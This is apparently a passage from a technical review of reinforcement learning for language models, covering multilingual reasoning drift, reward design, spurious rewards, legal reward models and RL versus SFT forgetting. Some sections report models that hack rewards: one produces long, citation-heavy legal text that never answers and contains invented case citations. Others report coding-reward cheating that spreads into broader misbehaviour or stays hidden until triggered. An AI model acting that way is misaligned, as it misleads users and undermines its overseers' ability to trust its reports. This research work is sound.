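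The switch to English happens because answers with English reasoning are more often correct, so GRPO reinforces them. Harder problems strengthen this effect. After 2,000 steps on GSM8K, 94.0% of Qwen's words were still Korean, compared with only 14.5% when the training also included harder problems. Its accuracy on Korean MATH500 problems was 46.7% with the harder problems and 27.1% without them.

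Before RL on Chinese problems, a larger OLMo model solved 46.4% of the test problems in both English and Chinese, and another 35.8% only in English. Afterwards, it solved 79.7% in both languages and 9.9% only in English. The extra accuracy came mostly from the model learning to apply its English reasoning to Chinese questions. This is re-weighting, but it is also very effective transfer for a user who only wants the answer.

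#### The cost of keeping the language

A reward for staying in the target language prevents most of the drift but reduces the gain in accuracy. For Llama in Ukrainian, adding a reward of 0.5 times the share of Ukrainian words raised that share from 0.3% to 81.6%. Accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 70.9% under the correctness reward alone. Since the model started at 53.8%, the language reward roughly halved its gain. Two other methods, giving a fixed bonus for mostly Ukrainian answers and removing mostly English ones, led to similar accuracy.

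Li and colleagues found that rewarding a model for reasoning in the requested language barely reduced its accuracy. They first trained Qwen3-4B on about 7,000 worked solutions in each of six languages, then trained it with PPO. With a reward for correctness alone, the model reasoned in the requested language in only 8.7% of its non-English answers. When correct answers also earned a bonus for using that language, the figure was 99.8%. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 60.5% and 60.1%.

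The two results conflict less than they appear to. In Ukrainian, the language reward reduced the accuracy gained from RL. Li and colleagues' model was already 61.4% accurate after SFT, so RL added no accuracy for the language reward to reduce. RL mainly stopped the model from repeating itself until it reached its output limit. Their experiment used one training seed and 70 test problems, but it does show that RL can preserve reasoning in a language once SFT has established it.

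### Marathi alone and Marathi with English

In *IRIS*, Gupta, Vyalla and colleagues (2026) report that adding English data can also help RL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, first with SFT and then with GRPO. During RL on Marathi alone, the reward stayed between 1.5 and 2.0 for 1,400 steps. With English problems added, it rose from about 1.8 to 3.2 over 1,600 steps. Gupta and colleagues conclude that English anchors the model's reasoning and is necessary for stable multilingual RL.

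The accuracy scores support a weaker conclusion. These are the results in per cent after SFT and GRPO, for three training sets of increasing difficulty:

| English share of training | Easy problems | Easy and medium | All three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.0 | 57.5 | 59.0 |
| 20% | 57.5 | 59.3 | 64.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.6 | 59.0 |

Training with 20% English gave the best result at every stage, but RL on Marathi alone also raised accuracy, from 38.3% to 41.0% on the easy set and from 55.7% to 59.0% on the full set. The reward can stay flat while accuracy rises because it also includes points for similarity to a reference solution, correct step numbering and whole-number answers.

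The mixed runs may also look better because English problems are easier for this model, which scored 85.3% on them after training on the full English set. If a fifth of the mixed test were in English, a model with 59.0% accuracy in Marathi would score about 64.3% overall, which would explain the whole advantage in the last column. On the same assumption, about seven points of the advantage on the easy set would remain.

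The choice of model also matters, because English data may help a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than one with better multilingual pretraining. Barua and colleagues found that mathematical pretraining had weakened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reasoning in other languages, and it solved only 3.2% of their problems when it reasoned in Marathi.

### The same RL with and without continued pretraining

The Thai legal study tried to isolate the effect of continued pretraining. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) made a similar comparison in Japanese between Qwen-3-8B and a version of Qwen-3-Swallow-8B, which other developers had built by continuing to pretrain Qwen-3-8B on Japanese.

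Both models received a short round of SFT on mathematics and programming solutions with the reasoning translated into Japanese. GRPO then rewarded correct answers, the right format and reasoning in Japanese. Within a few hundred steps, the Swallow model reasoned in Japanese every time. Qwen-3-8B used Japanese in only 6 of 192 samples after 4,000 steps, and still only 6 after 15,000. All six were on tasks that explicitly asked for Japanese.

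Extra steps did not help because the language reward gives no signal when the reasoning in every answer in a group is in English. Jinnai concludes that Japanese pretraining was necessary for the language reward to work.

Other differences between the models weaken that conclusion. The Swallow version had also been trained in instruction following and English reasoning, and the SFT problems came from a dataset already used in that training. Jinnai also deliberately stopped SFT early. Li and colleagues' Qwen3-4B originally reasoned in English for nearly all Spanish, French and Arabic problems, but after a fuller round of SFT it used the requested language 99.4% of the time. They did not test Japanese, but their result suggests that more SFT might have had the same effect on Qwen-3-8B as continued pretraining had on Swallow.

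Continued pretraining is not always enough either. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes models that were further pretrained on less than a billion tokens to learn Cantonese vocabulary and local knowledge, but this did not change the language they reasoned in. SFT on Cantonese reasoning then damaged the models, and the larger one's reasoning shrank to a tenth of its former length. RL with a reward for language and script finally produced Cantonese reasoning and recovered most of the lost ability.

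Kim and colleagues applied GRPO in Korean to three models without special preparation and found gains of only 0.2 to 3.4 points in mathematics. They argue that the models needed help connecting Korean questions to reasoning they could already do in English, rather than more knowledge of Korean. However, Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.1 points on Korean GSM8K problems in their study. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, its instruction-tuned version gained 7.9 points and still reasoned in Korean. Small gains may therefore come from the training method or the starting checkpoint as well as from the language.

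### When language-specific pretraining is worth it

The case for language-specific pretraining before RL rests on few direct comparisons. The Thai and Japanese studies both support it, but neither varied pretraining while keeping everything else fixed. They also did not vary the amount of added text, so they cannot establish the minimum number of tokens a model needs.

A strong multilingual model is often enough for mathematics, where only the answer matters. Li and colleagues gave the original Qwen3-4B 16 attempts at each problem. It solved 92.9% of the problems in both English and Swedish and 80.0% in Tamil, although it reasoned in English throughout. It solved only 54.3% in Swahili, so some languages still need better coverage. Dobler and colleagues also report strong transfer between languages, but find that training in the target language remains important, especially for languages with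 fewer resources.

If users need to read the reasoning in their own language, the most useful preparation is to train the model to write its reasoning in that language. SFT can do this if the model already knows the language reasonably well. *Think Natively* (2025) calls such a stage a prerequisite for effective multilingual GRPO. Continued pretraining is more likely to be worthwhile when the model knows the language too poorly for SFT to build on.

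The argument for language-specific pretraining is strongest for local knowledge. In Jinnai's tests of everyday moral judgement, the Swallow model scored 88.3% on scenarios from Japan, compared with 70.8% for Qwen-3-8B. The gap was much smaller on scenarios translated from English, where Swallow scored 75.9% and Qwen-3-8B scored 72.9%. RL on reasoning tasks did not increase Swallow's advantage on the Japanese scenarios, where the RL-trained model scored 86.7%.

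Legal tasks can depend mainly on recalling the law or on applying it. A model that answers from memory must have learned the statutes, and RL in another language will not teach them. If a search program puts the right sections in the prompt, the model mainly has to read and apply them, which a multilingual model may do well. The Thai tax test fell between these two cases because the search program often missed sections that the answer required.

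## How does the choice of reward affect what transfers?

The reward determines what counts as a good answer on the training problems, but its effect on other tasks is harder to predict. For two of the three models in the Thai legal study, the reward that gave better results on questions like those in training gave worse results on tax rulings. Most other comparisons of rewards also change the training problems, because a program can check the answer to an equation but not holiday advice.

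### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the two factors. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on 5,000 prompts at a time from three sources: competition mathematics, web questions that were mostly scientific, and open-ended chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with the correct one, or from a reward model, trained on human preferences, that scored the whole reply without seeing a correct answer. Every run used PPO with almost identical settings and no KL penalty.

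The table gives the results in per cent. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test open-ended replies, and their scores show how often another language model judges the tested model's reply better than one from a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval 2 score also corrects for reply length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
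| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

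The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to mathematics and code scores. Training on chat raised MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Training on the mathematics prompts with a verifier raised HumanEval scores by 24.4 points, although those prompts contained almost no programming. Training with the verifier still gave slightly higher scores on AIME, the hardest mathematics test.

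The quality of open-ended replies depended on both the reward and the training prompts. With a verifier, AlpacaEval scores stayed at 35.1 or below. General-Reasoner-4B, a public model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3. With the reward model, scores rose as the training prompts became more open-ended. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points when training on mathematics prompts and 12.7 when training on web questions.

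A verifier gives a clear explanation and a muddled one the same reward if both end in the right number. A reward model can tell them apart, but it has less to compare in solutions to a competition problem than in replies to an open request. The grid has no run that uses a verifier on chat prompts, because those prompts have no correct answers to check against.

The model trained on chat still led on open-ended tests when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge instead. Scores were lower overall with this judge, but the chat-trained model scored 21.9 on AlpacaEval, against 8.9 for the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. The chat-trained model also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

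#### Better reasoning or a usable answer

Yin and colleagues attribute the mathematics gains to better reasoning. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare even before training. However, they counted endless repetition and similar breakdowns as reasoning errors, so part of the fall may come from the model learning to finish its answers. The model hit the length limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts before RL and on 3.2% or fewer afterwards.

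The code gains are even harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9% on HumanEval before RL, well below the 4-billion-parameter model, and between 84.8% and 90.2% after it. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be so much worse at programming, so its low starting score probably reflects unusable answers.

The same training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, gives a better idea of what each reward adds:

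| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 43.6 | 54.9 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 46.8 | 56.7 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Web questions, verifier | 42.6 | 54.3 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 47.8 | 56.1 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 56.7 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

Llama's HumanEval score barely changed, and training with the verifier hardly improved its open-ended replies. Qwen's large gains in both areas with a verifier therefore probably came largely from learning to give complete, usable answers, which almost any sensible reward would teach. The reward model still improved Llama's open-ended replies considerably, and chat prompts helped more than mathematics prompts.

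The amount of training also affected the two kinds of task differently. With only 1,000 chat prompts, Qwen3-4B-Base already reached 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval. Its AlpacaEval score kept rising, from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with 5,000, although the larger sets also meant more training steps. That score dropped to 52.2 after a second stage of training on mathematics with a verifier, so training on one reward can reduce a quality that the reward does not measure.

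### Random rewards and Qwen's mathematics scores

If chat training improves mathematics almost as much as mathematics training does, an even less relevant reward might also work. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried rewards that ignored correctness altogether or favoured wrong answers. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and obtained these gains on MATH-500:

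| An answer earned a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| It matched a common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| A random draw with a 50% chance came up positive | 21.4 |
| It contained a box with something in it | 13.8 |

The results depended on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the flawed rewards, but models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly stayed level or got worse. OLMo improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward. Many papers had tested new rewards mainly on Qwen models, and these results suggest that some of the gains they reported are weak evidence that the new rewards work.

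#### Clipping as a source of bias

A random reward should have no effect on average, because it is as likely to reinforce an answer as to discourage it. In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect they observed to GRPO's clipping rule.

Clipping blocks only pushes that would move a word's probability further past the usual limit of a 20% change per update. It leaves pushes in the other direction in place, so it tends to pull probabilities back towards their old values. For a word with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward pulls roughly cancel.

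For a word with a probability of 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. A probability can't exceed 1, so the word never reaches the upper limit. Only the lower limit has an effect, and it pushes the probability up. The same is true of any word with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, so random rewards can make a model's most likely choices even more likely.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoned by writing Python code, even though it could not run the code. Before RL, about 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code. These were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. After training with any of the flawed rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more.

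The switch to code probably explains only part of the gain. If accuracy stayed at 60.9% for answers that use code and 28.0% for those that don't, raising the share that use code from 65% to 100% would add 0.35 × (60.9 − 28.0) = 11.5 points, about half of the 21.4 points gained with random rewards. The rest must come from something else, such as higher accuracy within each kind of answer.

#### The leaked-test objection

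The rest of the gain might come from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen reproduced none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set.

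Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorised. Since the answers were long decimals that a model would rarely match exactly, the reward depended on how close the answer a was to the correct value b:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1).

If the correct value is 10 and the model answers 10.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.78. Training with this reward steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding inaccuracy quickly ruined performance.

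This explanation is compatible with clipping, because clipping raises the probability of words that are already likely, as the words of a memorised answer tend to be. The dispute is over whether the training strengthened a useful way of reasoning or the recall of particular answers.

The leakage is well supported, but the arithmetic test does not prove that it caused the whole gain. Working through a long expression differs from solving a word problem or a geometry problem, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 might not help with arithmetic. New problems like those in MATH-500 would be a fairer test. The AIME 2025 exam comes closer, because its problems were written after the models' training data ended. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on that exam, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

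Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when the prompt used the official chat format. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, much of the apparent improvement from RL only restored the accuracy the model already had without that format.

#### What else could explain the gains

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats why random rewards can improve a model as an open question. Besides code reasoning and leaked tests, it describes a third explanation, that a strong model loses little from random rewards and may therefore improve. Its supporters argue that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and report gains on some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, rather than drawing on information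 in the reward.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the role of the model by comparing two versions of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of general pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other had received another 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so a lucky choice of rewarded answers cannot explain why their outcomes differed. Mid-training had added only 0.13% more text, so a small amount of selected data can change how a model responds to the same RL.

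Rewards based on a model's own confidence depend more directly on its prior. Suppose a reward favours the model's most common answer to a problem. If that answer is correct and appears in 60% of attempts, training will push accuracy on the problem towards 100%. If it is wrong and appears in 50% of attempts, while the correct answer appears in 40%, training will push accuracy towards zero.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that rewards of this kind make the model's initial preferences more extreme. In the paper's experiments, performance rose at first and then fell with every such method, and when it fell depended mainly on the model's prior. The paper therefore proposes using the timing of the fall as a quick test of how much a model would gain from ordinary RL.

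### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

A reward can also train a model to stop doing the task. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with a reward based on citation count, density of legal vocabulary and response length. They then tested the model on 320 yes/no questions from 16 LegalBench tasks.

| Measure | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a yes/no answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
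| Accuracy over all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The model learned to write long, heavily cited text that never reached a verdict. The reward did not depend on whether it answered the question. Citations earned credit whether or not they were genuine, and 89.3% of those the trained model produced were implausible, including altered names of real landmark cases. The Thai legal reward, by contrast, checked citations against the sections in the prompt.

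Before training, the model answered 288 questions and got 160 right. Afterwards, it answered about 35 and got about 23 right. Sahoo and Shenk take the higher accuracy as a sign that the model had kept its ability and was avoiding answers strategically. The increase is not evidence of better reasoning, because the two figures cover different sets of questions.

A model that answers only some questions can look more accurate without improving. Suppose that the model got 66% of 100 easier questions right, and half of the other 188 by guessing. It would get 66 + 94 = 160 of the original 288 questions right, which matches the actual result. If it later answered only 35 of the easier questions, its accuracy would be about 66% with no change in its reasoning. With only 35 answers, the estimate is also uncertain. The standard error is √(0.657 × 0.343 / 35) = 0.08, so the 95% range runs from about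 50% to 81%, which includes the original accuracy of 56%.

A fair comparison would use the original model's accuracy on the same 35 questions, or require the trained model to answer all 320. The second test would also show whether training had damaged the model's legal reasoning or only made it less likely to give an answer.

### Do legal reward models work on other law?

Counting citations is a crude measure of legal quality, so a developer might instead train a reward model to recognise good legal answers. The reward model must also generalise, because the answers it scores during RL, and perhaps the questions, will differ from those it was trained on.

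*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested this across countries. The study paired each of 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria with passages that did or did not contain the answer. Four language models answered the questions, and another model labelled the answers. Comparing these answers produced 1,220 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. When the passages did not contain the answer, the better response was to decline.

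The researchers trained language models to give the better answer in each pair a higher probability than the worse one, and used that probability as the reward score. For the test on US law, they combined the Victorian pairs with pairs from a general benchmark as training data. The table shows the percentage of times each model preferred the right answer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Housing law, before and after | Bar exam, before and after |
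|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 54.2 → 70.4 | 56.4 → 60.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.8 → 55.4 | 54.7 → 54.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8 → 53.0 | 60.7 → 61.5 |

Only Ministral's gain of 16.2 points on housing law is large. Before training, Ministral preferred "Yes" on almost every housing question, so it was right on all the questions where the answer was "Yes" and on only 0.3% of the others. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "Yes" questions and 74.2% of the others. Training corrected this bias and taught the model to distinguish some right answers from wrong ones. Its gain of 4.3 points on the bar exam is well within the margin of error.

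The general pairs may contribute as much to the transfer as the Victorian ones. Training on general pairs alone raised Ministral's accuracy on the Victorian test from 59.3% to 67.6%, while training on the original legal pairs alone raised it to only 61.9%. The legal pairs helped less partly because a correct refusal is usually shorter than an unsupported answer, so a model can learn to judge length instead of quality. When Franzone and colleagues rewrote answers to make the lengths more even and added the general pairs, accuracy reached 84.9%.

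They called their test set LegalRewardBench. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a separate benchmark of 1,331 human-checked pairs in Chinese, covering tasks from recalling statutes to predicting criminal sentences and drafting indictments. The most accurate judge was a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, at 86.9%. The best model trained specifically as a reward model reached 78.3%.

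Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model behind Yin and colleagues' strong chat results, scored only 70.9% on this benchmark, while a model from the same family built on Qwen3-8B scored 78.1%. The difference may come from pretraining, since Qwen's probably included more Chinese. A reward model's pretraining may therefore limit where its judgements can be trusted, much as a language model's pretraining affects what it gains from RL.

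Legal training did not reliably make a model a better judge. The legal model LegalOne-8B scored 74.7%, about one point below the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. Showing the judge a reference answer helped more, raising Claude Opus 4.7 to 91.8% and Qwen3-14B from 77.8% to 86.1%. Both Thai rewards used reference answers, but a developer will not have one for every new question.

Neither study used its legal reward models to train another model. Picking the better of two existing answers is also easier than scoring answers during RL, where reward hacking is a risk. The results therefore show some transfer of legal judgement, but they don't show that RL with these reward models would improve legal answers in another country.

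### From reward hacking to other misconduct

Learning to hack rewards on one task can change a model's behaviour on very different tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to misbehave in other ways. This increase was much smaller when the training prompts included a statement that hacking was acceptable.

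The instruction helps show why cheating affects other behaviour, because it changes what the cheating means without removing it. If the model had learned only a narrow coding trick, there would be little reason for its behaviour elsewhere to change, with or without the instruction. Pretraining could explain the wider effect. Ordinary text often describes people who cheat as dishonest in other ways too, so a model may represent cheating and other misconduct similarly. An update that makes forbidden cheating more likely could then do the same for related behaviour. If the prompt permits the hack, the same action is closer to following instructions, and reinforcing it need not strengthen the link with dishonesty.

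This is still an inference about what pretraining taught the model. A more direct test would vary how often the pretraining text associates cheating with other misconduct, then apply the same coding rewards. The base model also affects whether hacking begins. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a model cannot learn to exploit a faulty reward if it is too weak to produce the behaviour required. The paper also reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking in conditions where Qwen models of similar size did not.

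Inoculation prompting means telling a model during training that bad behaviour is acceptable, in order to limit its spread. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide such behaviour, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A model that behaves well on ordinary test prompts might still misbehave when a prompt resembles those used in training. Researchers should therefore test the model with and without the training instruction, and on prompts that look like the original coding tasks.

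## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

Several well-known comparisons have found that RL improves a model on unfamiliar tasks while SFT makes it worse. The Thai legal study partly fits this pattern, since SFT lowered the joint score of all three models on tax rulings. Later experiments with better SFT data and longer training removed much of the difference and sometimes reversed it. RL's more consistent advantage is that it damages the model's existing abilities less, largely because the model learns from its own answers.

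### New rules for cards and navigation

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave this debate its slogan with the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In the card game, the model combines four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. Training used compass directions such as "northeast", and the test used relative ones such as "slightly left".

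Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The table gives the percentage success rate under the new rules. The card scores are for whole games and the navigation scores are for single steps.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
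| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

When the rules of a task changed, most of the gap between RL and SFT came from SFT's losses. In text navigation, SFT lost 79.5 points and RL gained 11.0. RL gained more when the appearance changed and the rules stayed the same. After training on New York routes, RL raised the success rate in cities worldwide from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

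RL still needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original model in the text card game, every run failed because the model wrote long, unstructured replies from which the checker could not extract an answer. After too much SFT, however, RL could not restore performance under the new rules.

The RL model also received feedback after each attempt and could try again. Under the new card rules, RL added only 0.48 points with one attempt per problem, but 5.99 points with ten attempts and the same total computation. The gain therefore depended heavily on practice in correcting mistakes.

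### Mathematics training and other abilities

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 public reasoning models. Those trained with RL transferred better from mathematics to other tasks, while those trained with SFT often got worse at tasks that require little reasoning. Public models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a purely pretrained model, on the same mathematics problems once with each method. SFT used correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, and the RL method, GRPO, rewarded correct final answers. Each figure below averages four tests.

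| Tests | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning required | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports a score of 60.0 for RL on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores it lists average 51.0. Nearly all of SFT's gain on these tasks came from one planning test, on which RL gained almost as much. SFT lowered the programming score from 29.7 to 21.9, while RL raised it to 40.6.

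Lost knowledge probably explains only part of the losses in the last row. The SFT model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot invented information in an answer. Guessing yes or no would score far higher, so most of the model's replies probably contained no answer that the checker could parse. Such replies still fail the user, but they may be easier to fix than lost knowledge.

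RL has also done better than SFT in law and medicine. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that RL consistently beat SFT in legal translation, and cites a medical study in which RL scored 8 points higher than SFT on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions.

### Two equally good solutions

The usual explanation is that RL trains a model on its own answers, while SFT usually trains it on answers from another source. Since many tasks have several acceptable answers, two trained models can be equally accurate even if one is much further from the base model than the other.

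Suppose a question has two correct answers, X and Y:

| Answer | Base model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (correct) | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Y (correct) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both policies are right 90% of the time. If q is the base model's probability for an answer and π the trained policy's, the KL divergence in bits is the sum of q × log₂(q/π) over the answers:

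- Policy A: 0.40 log₂(0.40/0.72) + 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.18) + 0.50 log₂(0.50/0.10) = 0.74
- Policy B: 0.40 log₂(0.40/0.18) + 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.72) + 0.50 log₂(0.50/0.10) = 1.34

This version of the measure averages over the base model's answers. The KL penalty in RL averages over the trained model's answers instead, which gives 0.53 for Policy A and 1.61 for the other policy. Policy A is closer to the base model by both measures.

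RL tends towards policy A because the model samples X four times as often as Y and both earn the same reward. SFT leads to policy B if most of the training answers are Y, but it would also lead to policy A if there were four times as many X answers as Y answers.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove a general version of this in *RL's Razor*. Sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the policy closest to that model among all policies that are always correct. They also prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, RL reaches the closest such policy the model can represent. Real training may not meet those conditions, and the collapse to a single answer format that Zhao and colleagues observed does not fit the result.

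### Distance and forgetting

To test whether this distance predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, without a KL penalty, and measured their other abilities on six general benchmarks. RL left these abilities almost unchanged, while SFT substantially weakened them when it reached similar accuracy on the new task. The difference was largest for mathematics.

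In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a small network on images of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. For an even digit, any even number counted as correct. The further the network's answers about digits moved from its original ones, as measured by KL divergence, the more it forgot about clothing, and the relationship was the same for RL and SFT. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models.

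In the digit experiment, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the original network's answers. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. RL is therefore not inherently better at limiting forgetting, and SFT can cause less of it if the training answers are close enough to what the model would have produced. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a large shift on the new task disrupts older abilities.

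*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in four instruction-tuned models. SFT trained them on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the two largest models' gains on the trained task and average losses on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and trained task | SFT: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
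|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

RL clearly preserved more of the model's performance on other tasks than supervised fine-tuning did, but the near-zero losses also mean that it barely improved those tasks. These results support the claim that RL causes less forgetting, but not that it teaches skills that transfer.

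Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct answers that the model itself had written before training, and the result is hard to reconcile with the distance explanation. The proof in *RL's Razor* implies that such answers come from the always-correct policy closest to the original model, yet this SFT caused considerably more forgetting than RL for a similar gain. A limited set of answers may represent that policy poorly, so that repeated training on those answers pushes the model too far. A lower learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gain.

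SFT worked much better when the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the data. It then matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

### Varied prompts and written-out reasoning

Defenders of SFT argue that it did worse than reinforcement learning in early comparisons because its training data was poor. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card-game experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Models fine-tuned on bare answers again failed when the instructions changed.

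To find out why, they changed the instructions but kept scoring by the old rules. For instance, the new instructions might require answers in numbers, while the checker accepted only "up", "down", "left" and "right". Qwen2.5-7B still succeeded 93% of the time, so it could play but was ignoring the instructions, which had never varied during training.

Lin and colleagues then tried two remedies. They varied the instructions from example to example, and they replaced bare answers with written-out reasoning. These are Qwen2.5-7B's success rates in per cent:

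| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed as letters | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 92 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT on reasoning | 73 | 28 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 97 | 40 | 89 | 29 |
| RL after brief SFT on reasoning | 76 | 10 | 80 | 22 |

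Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed moves but barely helped with the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. The training cards were never worth more than 10, so that rule introduced new numbers as well as a new instruction. Written-out reasoning dealt with both. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point helped less with changed instructions than varying the prompts did, which suggests that this movement was not the main cause of the failure.

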